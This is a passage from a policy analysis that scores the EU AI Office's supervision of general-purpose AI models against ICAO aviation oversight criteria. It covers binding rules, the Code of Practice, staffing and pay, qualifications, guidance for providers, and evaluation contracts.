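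For general-purpose AI, the binding duties are in the AI Act itself. Under Article 53, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give downstream providers the information they need to use the model properly;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

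Two annexes list what the documentation must contain. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, Annex XI covers the technical documentation and Annex XII the information for downstream providers. An official can check what a provider has supplied against these lists.

Article 55 adds much more general duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't list specific tests or set a limit on acceptable risk, and "adequate" is open to interpretation.

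### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency:** a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires.
- **Copyright:** practical steps for the copyright policy, such as respecting machine-readable instructions that tell web crawlers to stay away from a site.
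- **Safety and security:** commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. They write a framework for managing the risks, define in advance which level of risk is acceptable, assess each model against it and report the results to the AI Office.

The third chapter is far more specific than Article 55. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. The framework is fairly similar to an airline's operations manual, since the company writes it, the authority receives it, and both can compare it with what the company does.

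Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, and Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as a signatory, but it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will enjoy increased trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. These are real incentives to sign, but a large company could easily decide to accept the extra paperwork rather than follow the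 Code.

The omnibus made the Code's limited status clearer. The Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The European Union removed this power, reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, so they do not need this approval. Instead, the Commission must assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, and providers can rely on a code that passes. A signatory that follows the Code fully could therefore, in theory, still infringe the Act. Article 89, which the omnibus did not amend, still refers to monitoring whether providers adhere to "approved codes of practice", although the approval procedure no longer exists.

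### Changing the rules

The Commission can update some parts of the Act without a new law, by means of delegated acts. These are measures that it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. For general-purpose models, it can change:

- the computing threshold and the benchmarks for classing a model as one with systemic risk;
- the criteria in Annex XIII for designating such models;
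- the measurement and calculation methods behind the documentation;
- the documentation lists in Annexes XI and XII.

A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. An act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission they won't object. The Commission received these powers in August 2024 for five years. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it, and either can revoke the powers at any time. In practice, the Commission should therefore expect to wait three to six months between finishing a new threshold and applying it, in addition to preparation time.

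### The marks for CE-2

The AI Office fails two of the four questions, one does not apply, and one lacks public evidence, so both scores are 0%. These scores look absurdly low for a body with more written rules on AI than almost any other regulator. They are partly a result of ICAO's all-or-nothing marking, which gives the AI Office no credit for partly meeting the requirements in Q5, Q7 and Q8.

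**Q5. Are there binding rules detailed enough to inspect against? Failed.** The documentation rules are detailed enough, but the safety rules, which matter most here, are not. An official who examines a provider outside the Code can check that a risk assessment exists, but no binding text states which risks it must cover, how thorough the tests must be or when the result is unacceptable. The Commission would have to argue each point from the general wording of Article 55.

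The mark could reasonably be higher, because good practice in AI safety changes quickly and detailed legal requirements could soon be out of date. Aviation has also moved towards rules that define a goal and let companies decide how to reach it. But ICAO still expects the regulations themselves to contain sufficient detail, and here most of the detail is optional. Article 56 allows the Commission to adopt binding common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but it found the Code adequate in August 2025, so it cannot use that power for now.

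**Q6. Do the rules conform with an international baseline? Not applicable.** General-purpose AI still has no counterpart to the SARPs, and the EU cannot create an international standard alone. The missing baseline could be grounds for a "failed" mark, but it would be odd to mark down one of the few authorities with binding rules because the others have not agreed on any.

The requirement also has a purpose in aviation that it lacks in the EU's oversight of AI. States accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a state's standards are lower, its aircraft and crews need special permission to enter another country's airspace. The EU does not accept other countries' certificates for AI models. It applies its own law to every provider on its market, so nobody depends on its rules matching another country's.

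Q6 could become applicable. Christoph mentions an international network that is developing shared approaches to evaluating advanced AI, with members including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. If governments turned this work into a common standard, Q6 would apply from then on. Ruling Q6 not applicable has no effect on the score for CE-2, which would be 0% either way, but it reduces the number of applicable questions on the whole scorecard to 31 at most.

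**Q7. Is there a working process for timely amendment? Without public evidence.** The Commission has the legal power to amend the thresholds and annexes, and the steps and deadlines are clear. ICAO also expects a state to have a process that reliably leads to amendments when they are needed, which means that somebody has to check regularly whether the rules are still right. The AI Office may do this internally, but there is no public record of such checks for the computing threshold or the documentation lists.

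Recent changes are weak evidence either way. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in July 2026, which is quick for EU legislation. But it was mainly meant to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it, and it left the computing threshold unchanged. The implementing regulation on evaluations and fines was new, so it isn't evidence of how well the Commission maintains existing rules. Counting these changes as sufficient evidence would raise CE-2 to one out of three, or 33%, on both scores.

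**Q8. Does a documented risk assessment justify the exemptions? Failed.** ICAO allows a state to exempt a company from a rule when full compliance isn't feasible. The company uses a safety risk assessment or technical study to show it can reach an equivalent level of safety in another way. The authority reviews it, sets conditions, documents the case and publishes the outcome. The company then has to review the exemption regularly and aim to stop needing it. ICAO also warns states not to use exemptions "to overcome an unpopular requirement".

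The AI Act's open-source exemption meets some of these criteria. It applies to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. These providers don't need to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers, but they still need to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act's preamble also gives a reason for the exemption, which is that open models are already fairly transparent.

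This is a reasonable justification with sensible limits, but it's not a risk assessment. The Commission published an impact assessment with its original proposal in 2021, but that proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the assessment can't have covered an exemption from that chapter.

The transition period for older models is harder to defend, because the only criterion is the release date. A small language model and the most capable model of July 2025 get the same two years, and the Act sets no interim conditions for either. Aviation has a similar phase-in when it applies a new design standard only to new aircraft types, but an older type still had to meet the standards in force when it was certified. An older AI model didn't have to meet any EU rules for general-purpose models. The interim measures are probably of little use against such a model before August 2027, because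 they require a finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and a provider can hardly infringe duties it doesn't have yet.

The EU handles one kind of exemption roughly as ICAO recommends: the Commission judges case by case whether a model above the computing threshold can stay out of the stricter class. A similar case-by-case review would have worked for at least the older models above the threshold, since there are probably only a few dozen of them.

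## The authority and its technical staff (critical elements 3 and 4)

The AI Office satisfies two of the eight questions on its organisation and staff, fails three, and has published too little for anyone to judge the other three. Only about 36 people work in the unit that oversees the most capable models. The Commission wants to hire more, but it can offer only EU pay, can hire only EU citizens, and is competing with AI companies for the same people.

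### What CE-3 requires

CE-3 requires authorities with stated safety functions, "sufficient and qualified personnel" and adequate funding. ICAO doesn't say how many inspectors are sufficient, because aviation differs too much between states. It expects each state to have a method for working out its staffing needs. The method must account for the size and complexity of the state's aviation and cover every technical discipline that oversight requires.

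A simple method would be to list the authority's tasks, estimate how often each comes up and how long it takes, and divide the total by the hours one person works in a year. These are invented numbers for a supervisor of AI models:

| Task | Times per year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a provider's safety report | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Evaluate a model in full | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
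| Follow up a serious incident | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| All tasks | | | 37,000 |

Assuming each person works 1,500 hours a year, this supervisor needs about 25 people if a full evaluation takes 2,000 hours and about 45 if it takes 5,000. A headcount of 36 could therefore be comfortable or about nine people too few, depending on how long an evaluation takes, which outsiders can't see.

ICAO's other recommendation, in Annex 19, is that states take measures, "such as remuneration and conditions of service", to recruit and retain qualified people for safety oversight. Although this is only a recommended practice, ICAO's manual says that authorities have to become competitive employers, with conditions that compare well with those in the industry, even if this means revising long-standing pay rules. The state must also give its technical staff guidance on ethics, personal conduct and how to avoid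 actual or perceived conflicts of interest.

### Supervising AI and promoting it

Many states run their own airports or air traffic control, so the government supervises itself. ICAO wants these states to clearly separate the regulator from the service provider. The two should not overlap in structure or report to the same senior managers, unless the state can show that it has robust checks and balances and that no conflict of interest is possible. Inspectors should treat the state's own provider as they would a private company.

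This rule applies to states that provide the service themselves, and the EU does not sell general-purpose models. When EU institutions use AI systems, the European Data Protection Supervisor, not the AI Office, oversees those systems, so the EU already does roughly what ICAO recommends.

But the AI Office does promote European AI. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units. One is for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. The other four are for excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. The Office's tasks include making the EU more competitive, and it supports programmes such as GenAI4EU, which helps develop new uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector.

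One director, Lucilla Sioli, is in charge of all six units. She also ran the safety unit from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report based on one by POLITICO. If ICAO's rule applied, this structure would be hard to defend, because the same person is responsible for investigating European developers and for helping European AI grow.

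The conflict is weaker than in aviation, though, where a government that owns an airline loses money when its inspectors ground the planes. Fining Mistral AI, a French developer, would be awkward for the Commission's industrial policy but wouldn't cost the Commission money.

The AI Office also faces political pressure from outside. Many of the companies it supervises are American, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* (2026), a Swedish news report, quotes a warning from Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, that the US administration may treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. An agency outside the Commission might find it easier to ignore trade disputes, but ICAO treats an autonomous authority as optional, and its definition of a civil aviation authority covers economic as well as safety regulation.

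### How many people supervise the models

The published staff numbers look inconsistent, mostly because they count different groups. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave one set in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, the member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reports the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

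Other sources gave staffing figures around the start of enforcement in August 2026, including Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes staffing about a year earlier.

| Date | Staff | Who is included | Source |
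|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 | More than 125 | Whole AI Office | Transformer |
| Some months before August 2026 | More than 140 | Whole AI Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Same reply | Over 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| Just before 2 August 2026 | 37 | Officials in the AI safety unit | tportal |
| Just before 2 August 2026 | 71 | AI safety unit plus regulation and compliance unit | Politis |
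| August 2026 | About 145 | Whole AI Office | Dagens PS |
| August 2026 | About 35 | People overseeing the most powerful models (a researcher's estimate) | Dagens PS |

The safety unit is the closest match to an aviation inspectorate. The figure of 140 or 145 is wrong for this comparison because it includes the four units that mainly promote AI. The safety unit may have shrunk slightly between Virkkunen's reply and August, or she may have counted people the journalists left out, such as trainees or seconded experts.

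The figure of 71 is too high because the regulation and compliance unit, which shares responsibility for general-purpose models with the safety unit, has many other jobs. According to a European Commission job notice (2025), it also prepares legislation and guidance for the whole AI Act, follows the work on technical standards, provides the secretariat for the board of national authorities, and coordinates the AI Office's staff and money. The number of people who supervise general-purpose models is therefore between 36 and 71, and probably closer to 36. Some of them will also have to supervise the AI systems that the omnibus added to the Office's responsibilities.

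Most outside estimates of the staff the Office needs are much higher. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so it's unclear how many models or evaluations the number is based on. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the two enforcement units. According to Dagens PS, supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. The three estimates are fairly close, but without the calculations readers can't tell whether they are independent of each other.

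### Recruitment

The Commission has announced several rounds of hiring. In about September 2025, the AI Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to roughly 160 staff. It had about 145 in August 2026, so either it hired fewer people than planned or others left. In November 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to recruit 53 more people to work on centralised enforcement and on a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision.

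The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announces the latest recruitment round, with applications due in September 2026. The Commission expects about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027, mainly in the two enforcement units. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. That figure may be a misreport of the same 40 posts, or of the 37 people already in the safety unit, so adding the 38 to the 40 could overstate the hiring.

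If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. Their staff would grow by more than half but would still be 49 short of Pour Demain's number for 2030, even if everyone worked only on general-purpose models.

Earlier staffing promises are a reason for caution. In December 2023 the Commission promised 80 additional people for the AI Act, according to an opinion piece in European Business Review. A year later, that headcount seemed to be spread across the whole AI Office, including its work on international coordination and AI for societal good.

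### Money

The public budget figures are even less useful than the staff numbers, because there is no published figure for the supervision of general-purpose models. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, puts the budget of the whole AI Office at €46.5 million. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government but doesn't enforce any law, started with £100 million, more than twice as much.

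The money comes from the EU budget, so the Parliament and the national governments must approve it. The European Commission warns applicants that the 40 new posts depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and that it may postpone or stop the recruitment.

Two other EU supervisors can charge the companies they supervise. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines a yearly fee to cover its supervision costs, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. The EU Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft designs, charges for its certificates and also receives money from the EU budget. ICAO leaves the choice to each state, but says states need to balance the cost of their authority against the industry's ability to contribute.

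The AI Act has no such fee for model providers. Copying the Digital Services Act's formula would only partly solve the problem. A provider with a profit of €20 billion could pay up to €10 million a year, enough to employ a good number of specialists. But a provider that makes a loss would pay nothing, even if it builds very capable models. EASA's approach of charging for work done would fit better, for example with a fixed price for each model evaluation. Both approaches would pose some risk to independence, because the supervisor's income would come from the companies it supervises.

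### The marks for CE-3

The AI Office satisfies one of the four questions and fails two, and there is no public evidence on the fourth. Its strict score is 25% and its lenient score is 33%.

**Q9. Does the authority have stated functions, and is it separate from conflicting roles? Satisfied.** The Commission has published the Office's tasks in some detail, from classifying models with systemic risk to investigating infringements. ICAO's separation rule doesn't apply as long as the EU doesn't provide models itself. Someone who considers promoting an industry a conflicting role could reasonably mark this "failed", because the staff who promote the industry and the staff who supervise it share a director.

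**Q10. Does the authority have adequate finance? Failed.** All the evidence suggests that the Office is underfunded, but it isn't conclusive. It consists of Pour Demain's judgement, Christoph's view that the Office is significantly under-resourced, and the Commission's wish to increase its enforcement staff by more than half with money it didn't yet have. An ICAO auditor would also ask which planned work the Office had cancelled or delayed for lack of money, and that isn't public.

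**Q11. Is there a published method for working out staffing needs? Without public evidence.** The Commission presumably had a reason for choosing 40 posts, but it hasn't published one. ICAO requires a state to have a method but not to publish it. The mark therefore rests on the Commission not having published a method, and a single internal document could change it to "satisfied".

**Q12. Are pay and conditions competitive, and are there rules on conflicts of interest? Failed.** The Office fails because of pay, though it does have rules on conflicts of interest. According to the July 2026 call, the posts are subject to such rules, and the EU's Staff Regulations require staff to inform their institution before taking a new job within two years of leaving.

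According to Transformer, AI Office salaries in recent job postings ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. McNamara told the website that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts can earn. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures.

EU pay also depends on things that matter little to an AI company, such as whether an employee has children. *The AI Office is hiring*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimated monthly take-home pay for technology specialists in 2024. Someone with two years of experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would receive about €4,180, or about €4,670 with more than five years of experience. Two children under six would add another €1,500, about three times as much as the extra experience.

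The European Commission has little room to improve a job offer. When it advertised for a team leader in 2025, it asked for at least five years of legal experience, including four in a leading role. An outside recruit on a temporary contract would normally start at AD5, the lowest pay grade for administrators. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 if the labour market or the candidate's experience justified it, and AD8, the maximum, only "under very exceptional circumstances".

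Retention is a problem too. Contract staff in these posts start on one-year contracts and can stay for at most six years. Temporary staff can stay for at most five under the 2025 notice. Even a specialist who likes the job therefore has to leave unless they get a different kind of contract, for example by becoming a permanent official. This does not seem to meet a recommendation to retain people. The AI Office does not control EU-wide civil service pay scales, but ICAO judges the state, and the EU could change the scales.

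### What CE-4 requires

CE-4 is about the quality of the technical staff: their minimum qualifications, their initial and recurrent training, and the records of that training.

ICAO's manual describes how an authority should train its technical staff. Senior management signs a training policy, and the authority writes a training programme for each technical position and a training plan for each person who holds one. New inspectors take basic courses, observe an experienced colleague, work under supervision and are assessed before they may inspect anything on their own. The courses must cover the authority's own rules and procedures as well as technical subjects, because a good pilot doesn't necessarily know how to collect evidence. The authority records each stage.

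Ideally, an inspector's qualifications should match those of the people they inspect, but ICAO doesn't expect this in every case. It does expect the inspectors as a team to be as knowledgeable, qualified and experienced in the relevant areas as the organisation they inspect, which for the AI Office could be Google or OpenAI.

### Whom the AI Office hires

The Commission's first call for technology specialists, in March 2024, required a master's degree in computer science, engineering or another relevant field, and at least one year in a technical job. The Commission hired 27 of these specialists in two rounds that year, according to Transformer.

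The 2026 call is looser for technology specialists, with no particular degree subject or minimum experience required. Applicants should instead identify with one or more of ten profiles, which include machine learning, model security, safety testing, auditing, computing hardware and forecasting. Lawyers still need a law degree and two or three years of relevant experience, depending on the degree, including hands-on work in audits, investigations or compliance. Paralegals need a diploma and two years of experience.

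Everyone also has to meet the general conditions for contract staff. The European Commission (2026) sets these out for the senior group, which includes the technology specialists, in a vacancy notice for a legal officer. Applicants must be EU citizens, have a degree from a course of at least three years, know two official EU languages, and pass a test. The person hired must document their qualifications and complete a nine-month probation.

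The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. Hiring also takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

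The AI Office has still attracted some strong people. Jan Brauner came to the safety unit from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the AI Security Institute. At least two people left the AI Office for the AI Security Institute in 2025, judging by their LinkedIn profiles. Two departures are not many for an office of more than 125 people, but they would matter more if both came from the safety unit. The Commission hasn't published a turnover rate.

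The Office was slow to fill its senior posts. The safety unit got a permanent head, Matthieu Delescluse, in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in the Commission, where he worked on telecoms policy and roaming prices, but tportal notes that he has no direct experience in AI safety. This needn't disqualify him, because running a unit partly depends on knowing how the Commission works, but it makes the post of lead scientific adviser more important. That post took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and by about the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, according to Politis.

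### The Scientific Panel

The AI Office can also turn to the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel, whom Article 68 of the AI Act requires to be independent of AI providers. According to *Call experts for the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel*, an announcement by Portugal's public research funder, FCT, the Commission wanted people with experience of general-purpose models, their impacts, or related subjects such as model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the panel first met shortly before August 2026.

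Using outsiders is compatible with ICAO's method. ICAO suggests that an authority which can't employ every kind of specialist should keep a small, competent core of its own technical staff and borrow or hire the rest. It also describes a problem AI supervisors would recognise, which is that in many small states the only doctors who know enough aviation medicine to check the pilots' medical examiners are examiners themselves. ICAO's solution is to borrow doctors from other states. The AI Office could similarly borrow evaluators from the UK or Japan, if those governments were willing.

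The panel can't replace the AI Office's own staff, however. It also serves the national authorities, and its members presumably have other jobs. The Office still needs people who can ask the experts the right questions and notice when an answer is wrong. It needs the same skills on its own staff to use the help it gets from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos.

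### The marks for CE-4

The AI Office satisfies one of the four questions and fails another, and there is no public evidence on the other two. Its strict score is 25% and its lenient score is 50%.

**Q13. Are there minimum qualifications for technical staff? Satisfied.** The first call for technology specialists set clear requirements, and the general conditions set minimum requirements for every later call. The 2026 call makes this a close decision, because an aviation authority that recruited airworthiness inspectors with a degree in any subject and no minimum experience would probably get a finding. But the Commission has good reasons to be flexible, since excellent AI engineers come from many subjects. Most people hired under the 2026 call will start in 2027.

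**Q14. Is there a programme of initial and recurrent training? Without public evidence.** The Commission promises its recruits plenty of training opportunities, but ICAO asks for something more specific, such as a written list of what a model evaluator must learn before leading an evaluation. The AI Office may well have one. Legal officers' duties include contributing to training, which suggests that some training exists but doesn't show what it covers or who has to take it.

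**Q15. Does the authority keep training records? Without public evidence.** This is another case of non-disclosure, since training records are personnel files and no authority would publish them. An ICAO auditor would ask to see a few and could probably settle the question in less than an hour.

**Q16. Is the team collectively as competent as the developers it inspects? Failed.** This is the most debatable of the eight marks. In the Office's favour, most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, some have worked at leading institutions, and 60 outside experts can help.

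ICAO's test is whether the team's expertise matches that of the organisation under inspection in all relevant areas. The safety unit has fewer than 40 people to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation at every major developer. Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity as the main technical background, so it is unclear how well the unit can cover the other three risks. Christoph adds that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so hiring outsiders won't easily fill the gaps.

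One could also argue for a rating of "without public evidence", because the AI Office hasn't published a breakdown of its staff's skills. That rating would leave the strict score for CE-4 at 25% but raise the lenient score to 100%, based on a single satisfied question about job requirements.

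## Guidance, tools and safety-critical information (critical element 5)

The AI Office has given model providers a fair amount of written guidance. Much less is public about the manuals and test equipment that its own staff use, or about how it would warn the industry if someone discovered a dangerous flaw. The AI Office satisfies one of the four CE-5 questions, and there is too little public evidence to judge the other three.

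### What CE-5 requires

ICAO puts three rather different things into this element:

- **Procedures and equipment:** everything the authority's own inspectors work with, from manuals and checklists to offices and transport.
- **Guidance for industry:** explanations of how companies should follow the rules, often with templates.
- **Safety-critical information:** urgent news about hazards, which has to spread quickly.

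The procedures should together form an inspector's handbook. An authority can start from another state's handbook but has to adapt it to its own law and organisation. According to ICAO, each procedure should answer the question "Who does what, how, when and in coordination with whom?"

For the inspection of an airline's maintenance base, the "who" in the handbook is the job position that carries out the inspection and the person who can sign the report or order a penalty. The "what" is the steps and the expected result, usually a report on a standard form. The "how" includes which records to examine and which to copy, so that someone else can retrace the inspection later. The "when" is the longest permitted interval between inspections and a deadline for each step. If the base is abroad, the coordination might be with a foreign authority. A checklist can add, for each item, whether the inspector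 should read a document or look at the equipment.

With a good handbook, two inspectors should reach much the same result at the same base, and their managers can check that they did the work properly.

ICAO gives two examples of safety-critical information, airworthiness directives and notices to airmen (NOTAMs). An airworthiness directive is a binding order that an authority issues when it learns of an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft or a part. Owners must then inspect, repair or replace something by a deadline. A NOTAM is a short message to pilots about something that affects their flight, such as a closed runway or a broken radio beacon. Both have a standard format and an authority responsible for issuing them, and the people who need them know where to look.

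### Guidance for model providers

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models deal mainly with who has to follow the rules. As a rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The computation threshold for the stricter class is 100 times higher. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

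Virkkunen said the guidelines would support the "smooth and effective" application of the Act (Chee, 2025, *AI Models With Systemic Risks Given Pointers on Complying With EU Rules*, Reuters). But they came out only about two weeks before the duties began on 2 August 2025, which was late for a company that still had to work out whether it was a provider.

The training-content template also dates from July 2025. Providers use it to publish a summary of a model's training data, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites and data from users. Most providers have to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. This is far more precise than the Act, which only requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary.

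In August 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in its informal compliance dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). This looks more like a failure of compliance than of guidance, since the form for the summaries had been available for a year.

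Companies can also ask questions through the AI Act Service Desk, an online help service that the Commission opened in October 2025. The Commission has wanted to automate some of this help, and its tender documents, *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* (2025), are for chatbots that help implement the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects more of providers after a year of informal help. Mätzler says the Office assumes they have used the time to check whether they are covered and to prepare their documents.

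Guidance for other parts of the AI Act has been slower. When the European Commission announced that new transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes would apply from 2 August 2026, its guidelines on those rules were still in draft. The guidelines concern AI systems rather than models, so the delay doesn't count against the Office here.

### Procedures for the AI Office's own staff

No inspector's handbook for model supervision is public. The closest substitute is the implementing regulation on evaluations, which tells providers and outside experts what to expect. Measured against ICAO's test for a procedure, it answers some of the questions:

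| ICAO's question | What the public rules settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The Commission orders access and can appoint outside experts | Which official decides, and who approves the result |
| Does what? | The order specifies the access that the provider must give | The steps of the evaluation and the form of the final report |
| How? | The kinds of access, and the security duties of the experts | The tests, the pass marks and the records to keep |
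| When? | Each order sets a deadline for access | How long an evaluation may take, and how often to repeat it |
| With whom? | Members of the Scientific Panel or other experts | How to involve national authorities |

Most of the missing details belong in internal instructions rather than a regulation, and aviation law doesn't contain them either. The AI Office may well have such instructions. In its 2026 recruitment call, the European Commission sought paralegals to maintain "procedure manuals" and update enforcement manuals, and operations specialists to improve internal workflows, sort incoming messages and flag missed deadlines. The AI Office also has documented internal procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

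These are signs that the office documents its work, but they don't show whether it has a manual that would tell a new evaluator how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. In 2025 the Commission was still looking for contractors to write at least part of such a manual.

### Tools, computing and outside help

The contractors' work comes from a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk, and the sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps.

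The five risk lots have similar tasks. Each lot's contractor organises workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and when the risk becomes too high. It builds new tests that only the Commission can see, and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments, which would fill some of the gaps in the table above. It carries out more complex evaluations on request, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. It also briefs the Office regularly on new models, incidents and ways of getting around safeguards.

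The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives the budgets of the first four lots, leaving about €2.3 million for the other two.

| Lot | Budget | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
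| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €2.3 million with lot 6 | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | €2.3 million with lot 5 | Unclear |

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI systems, leads the consortium, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three more organisations as subcontractors (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). If the consortium receives the full budget, the six organisations will share €600,000 a year for three years, enough for a handful of specialists. A single large uplift study could use up a good part of it.

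Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, leads the work on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January, presumably 2026, and will run until the end of 2028. The team will also design a "technical compliance toolkit".

Both announcements describe planned work, so they don't show which tools the AI Office had received by December 2026. The tests are supposed to remain private, so outsiders might never learn whether they exist or how good they are.

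SaferAI, one of the partners, could cause a minor embarrassment. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it was among the organisations behind a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". The Commission's independence rules for outside evaluators concern ties with AI providers, so campaigning for strict enforcement doesn't disqualify an evaluator. A provider that did badly in an evaluation would probably bring up the letter anyway.

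The AI Office may not need much computing power of its own for testing, since it can require providers to give it access to their systems. An order for access can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). Without such requirements, a provider could formally comply while making the model too slow to test. The European Commission can also appoint evaluators through ordinary public procurement, which would presumably suit the contractors from the tender.

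Security is harder to judge. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check that they have access to suitable information-security protocols, which the expert must follow throughout. A model's weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the provider's infrastructure. If the weights had to leave it, the AI Office would need a very secure place to store them, and neither the regulation nor the tender notice describes one.

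### Can the AI Office warn others quickly?

The AI Office opened three reporting channels at the start of enforcement, all of which bring information into the Office. Anyone can use the complaint tool to report AI systems that the Office supervises, but not breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. People who work with a provider can use the whistleblower tool anonymously. Downstream providers can use the third channel to report suspected infringements by the company whose model they use. Help Net Security mentions only one way the Office can pass information on, which is by forwarding a complaint to a national authority.

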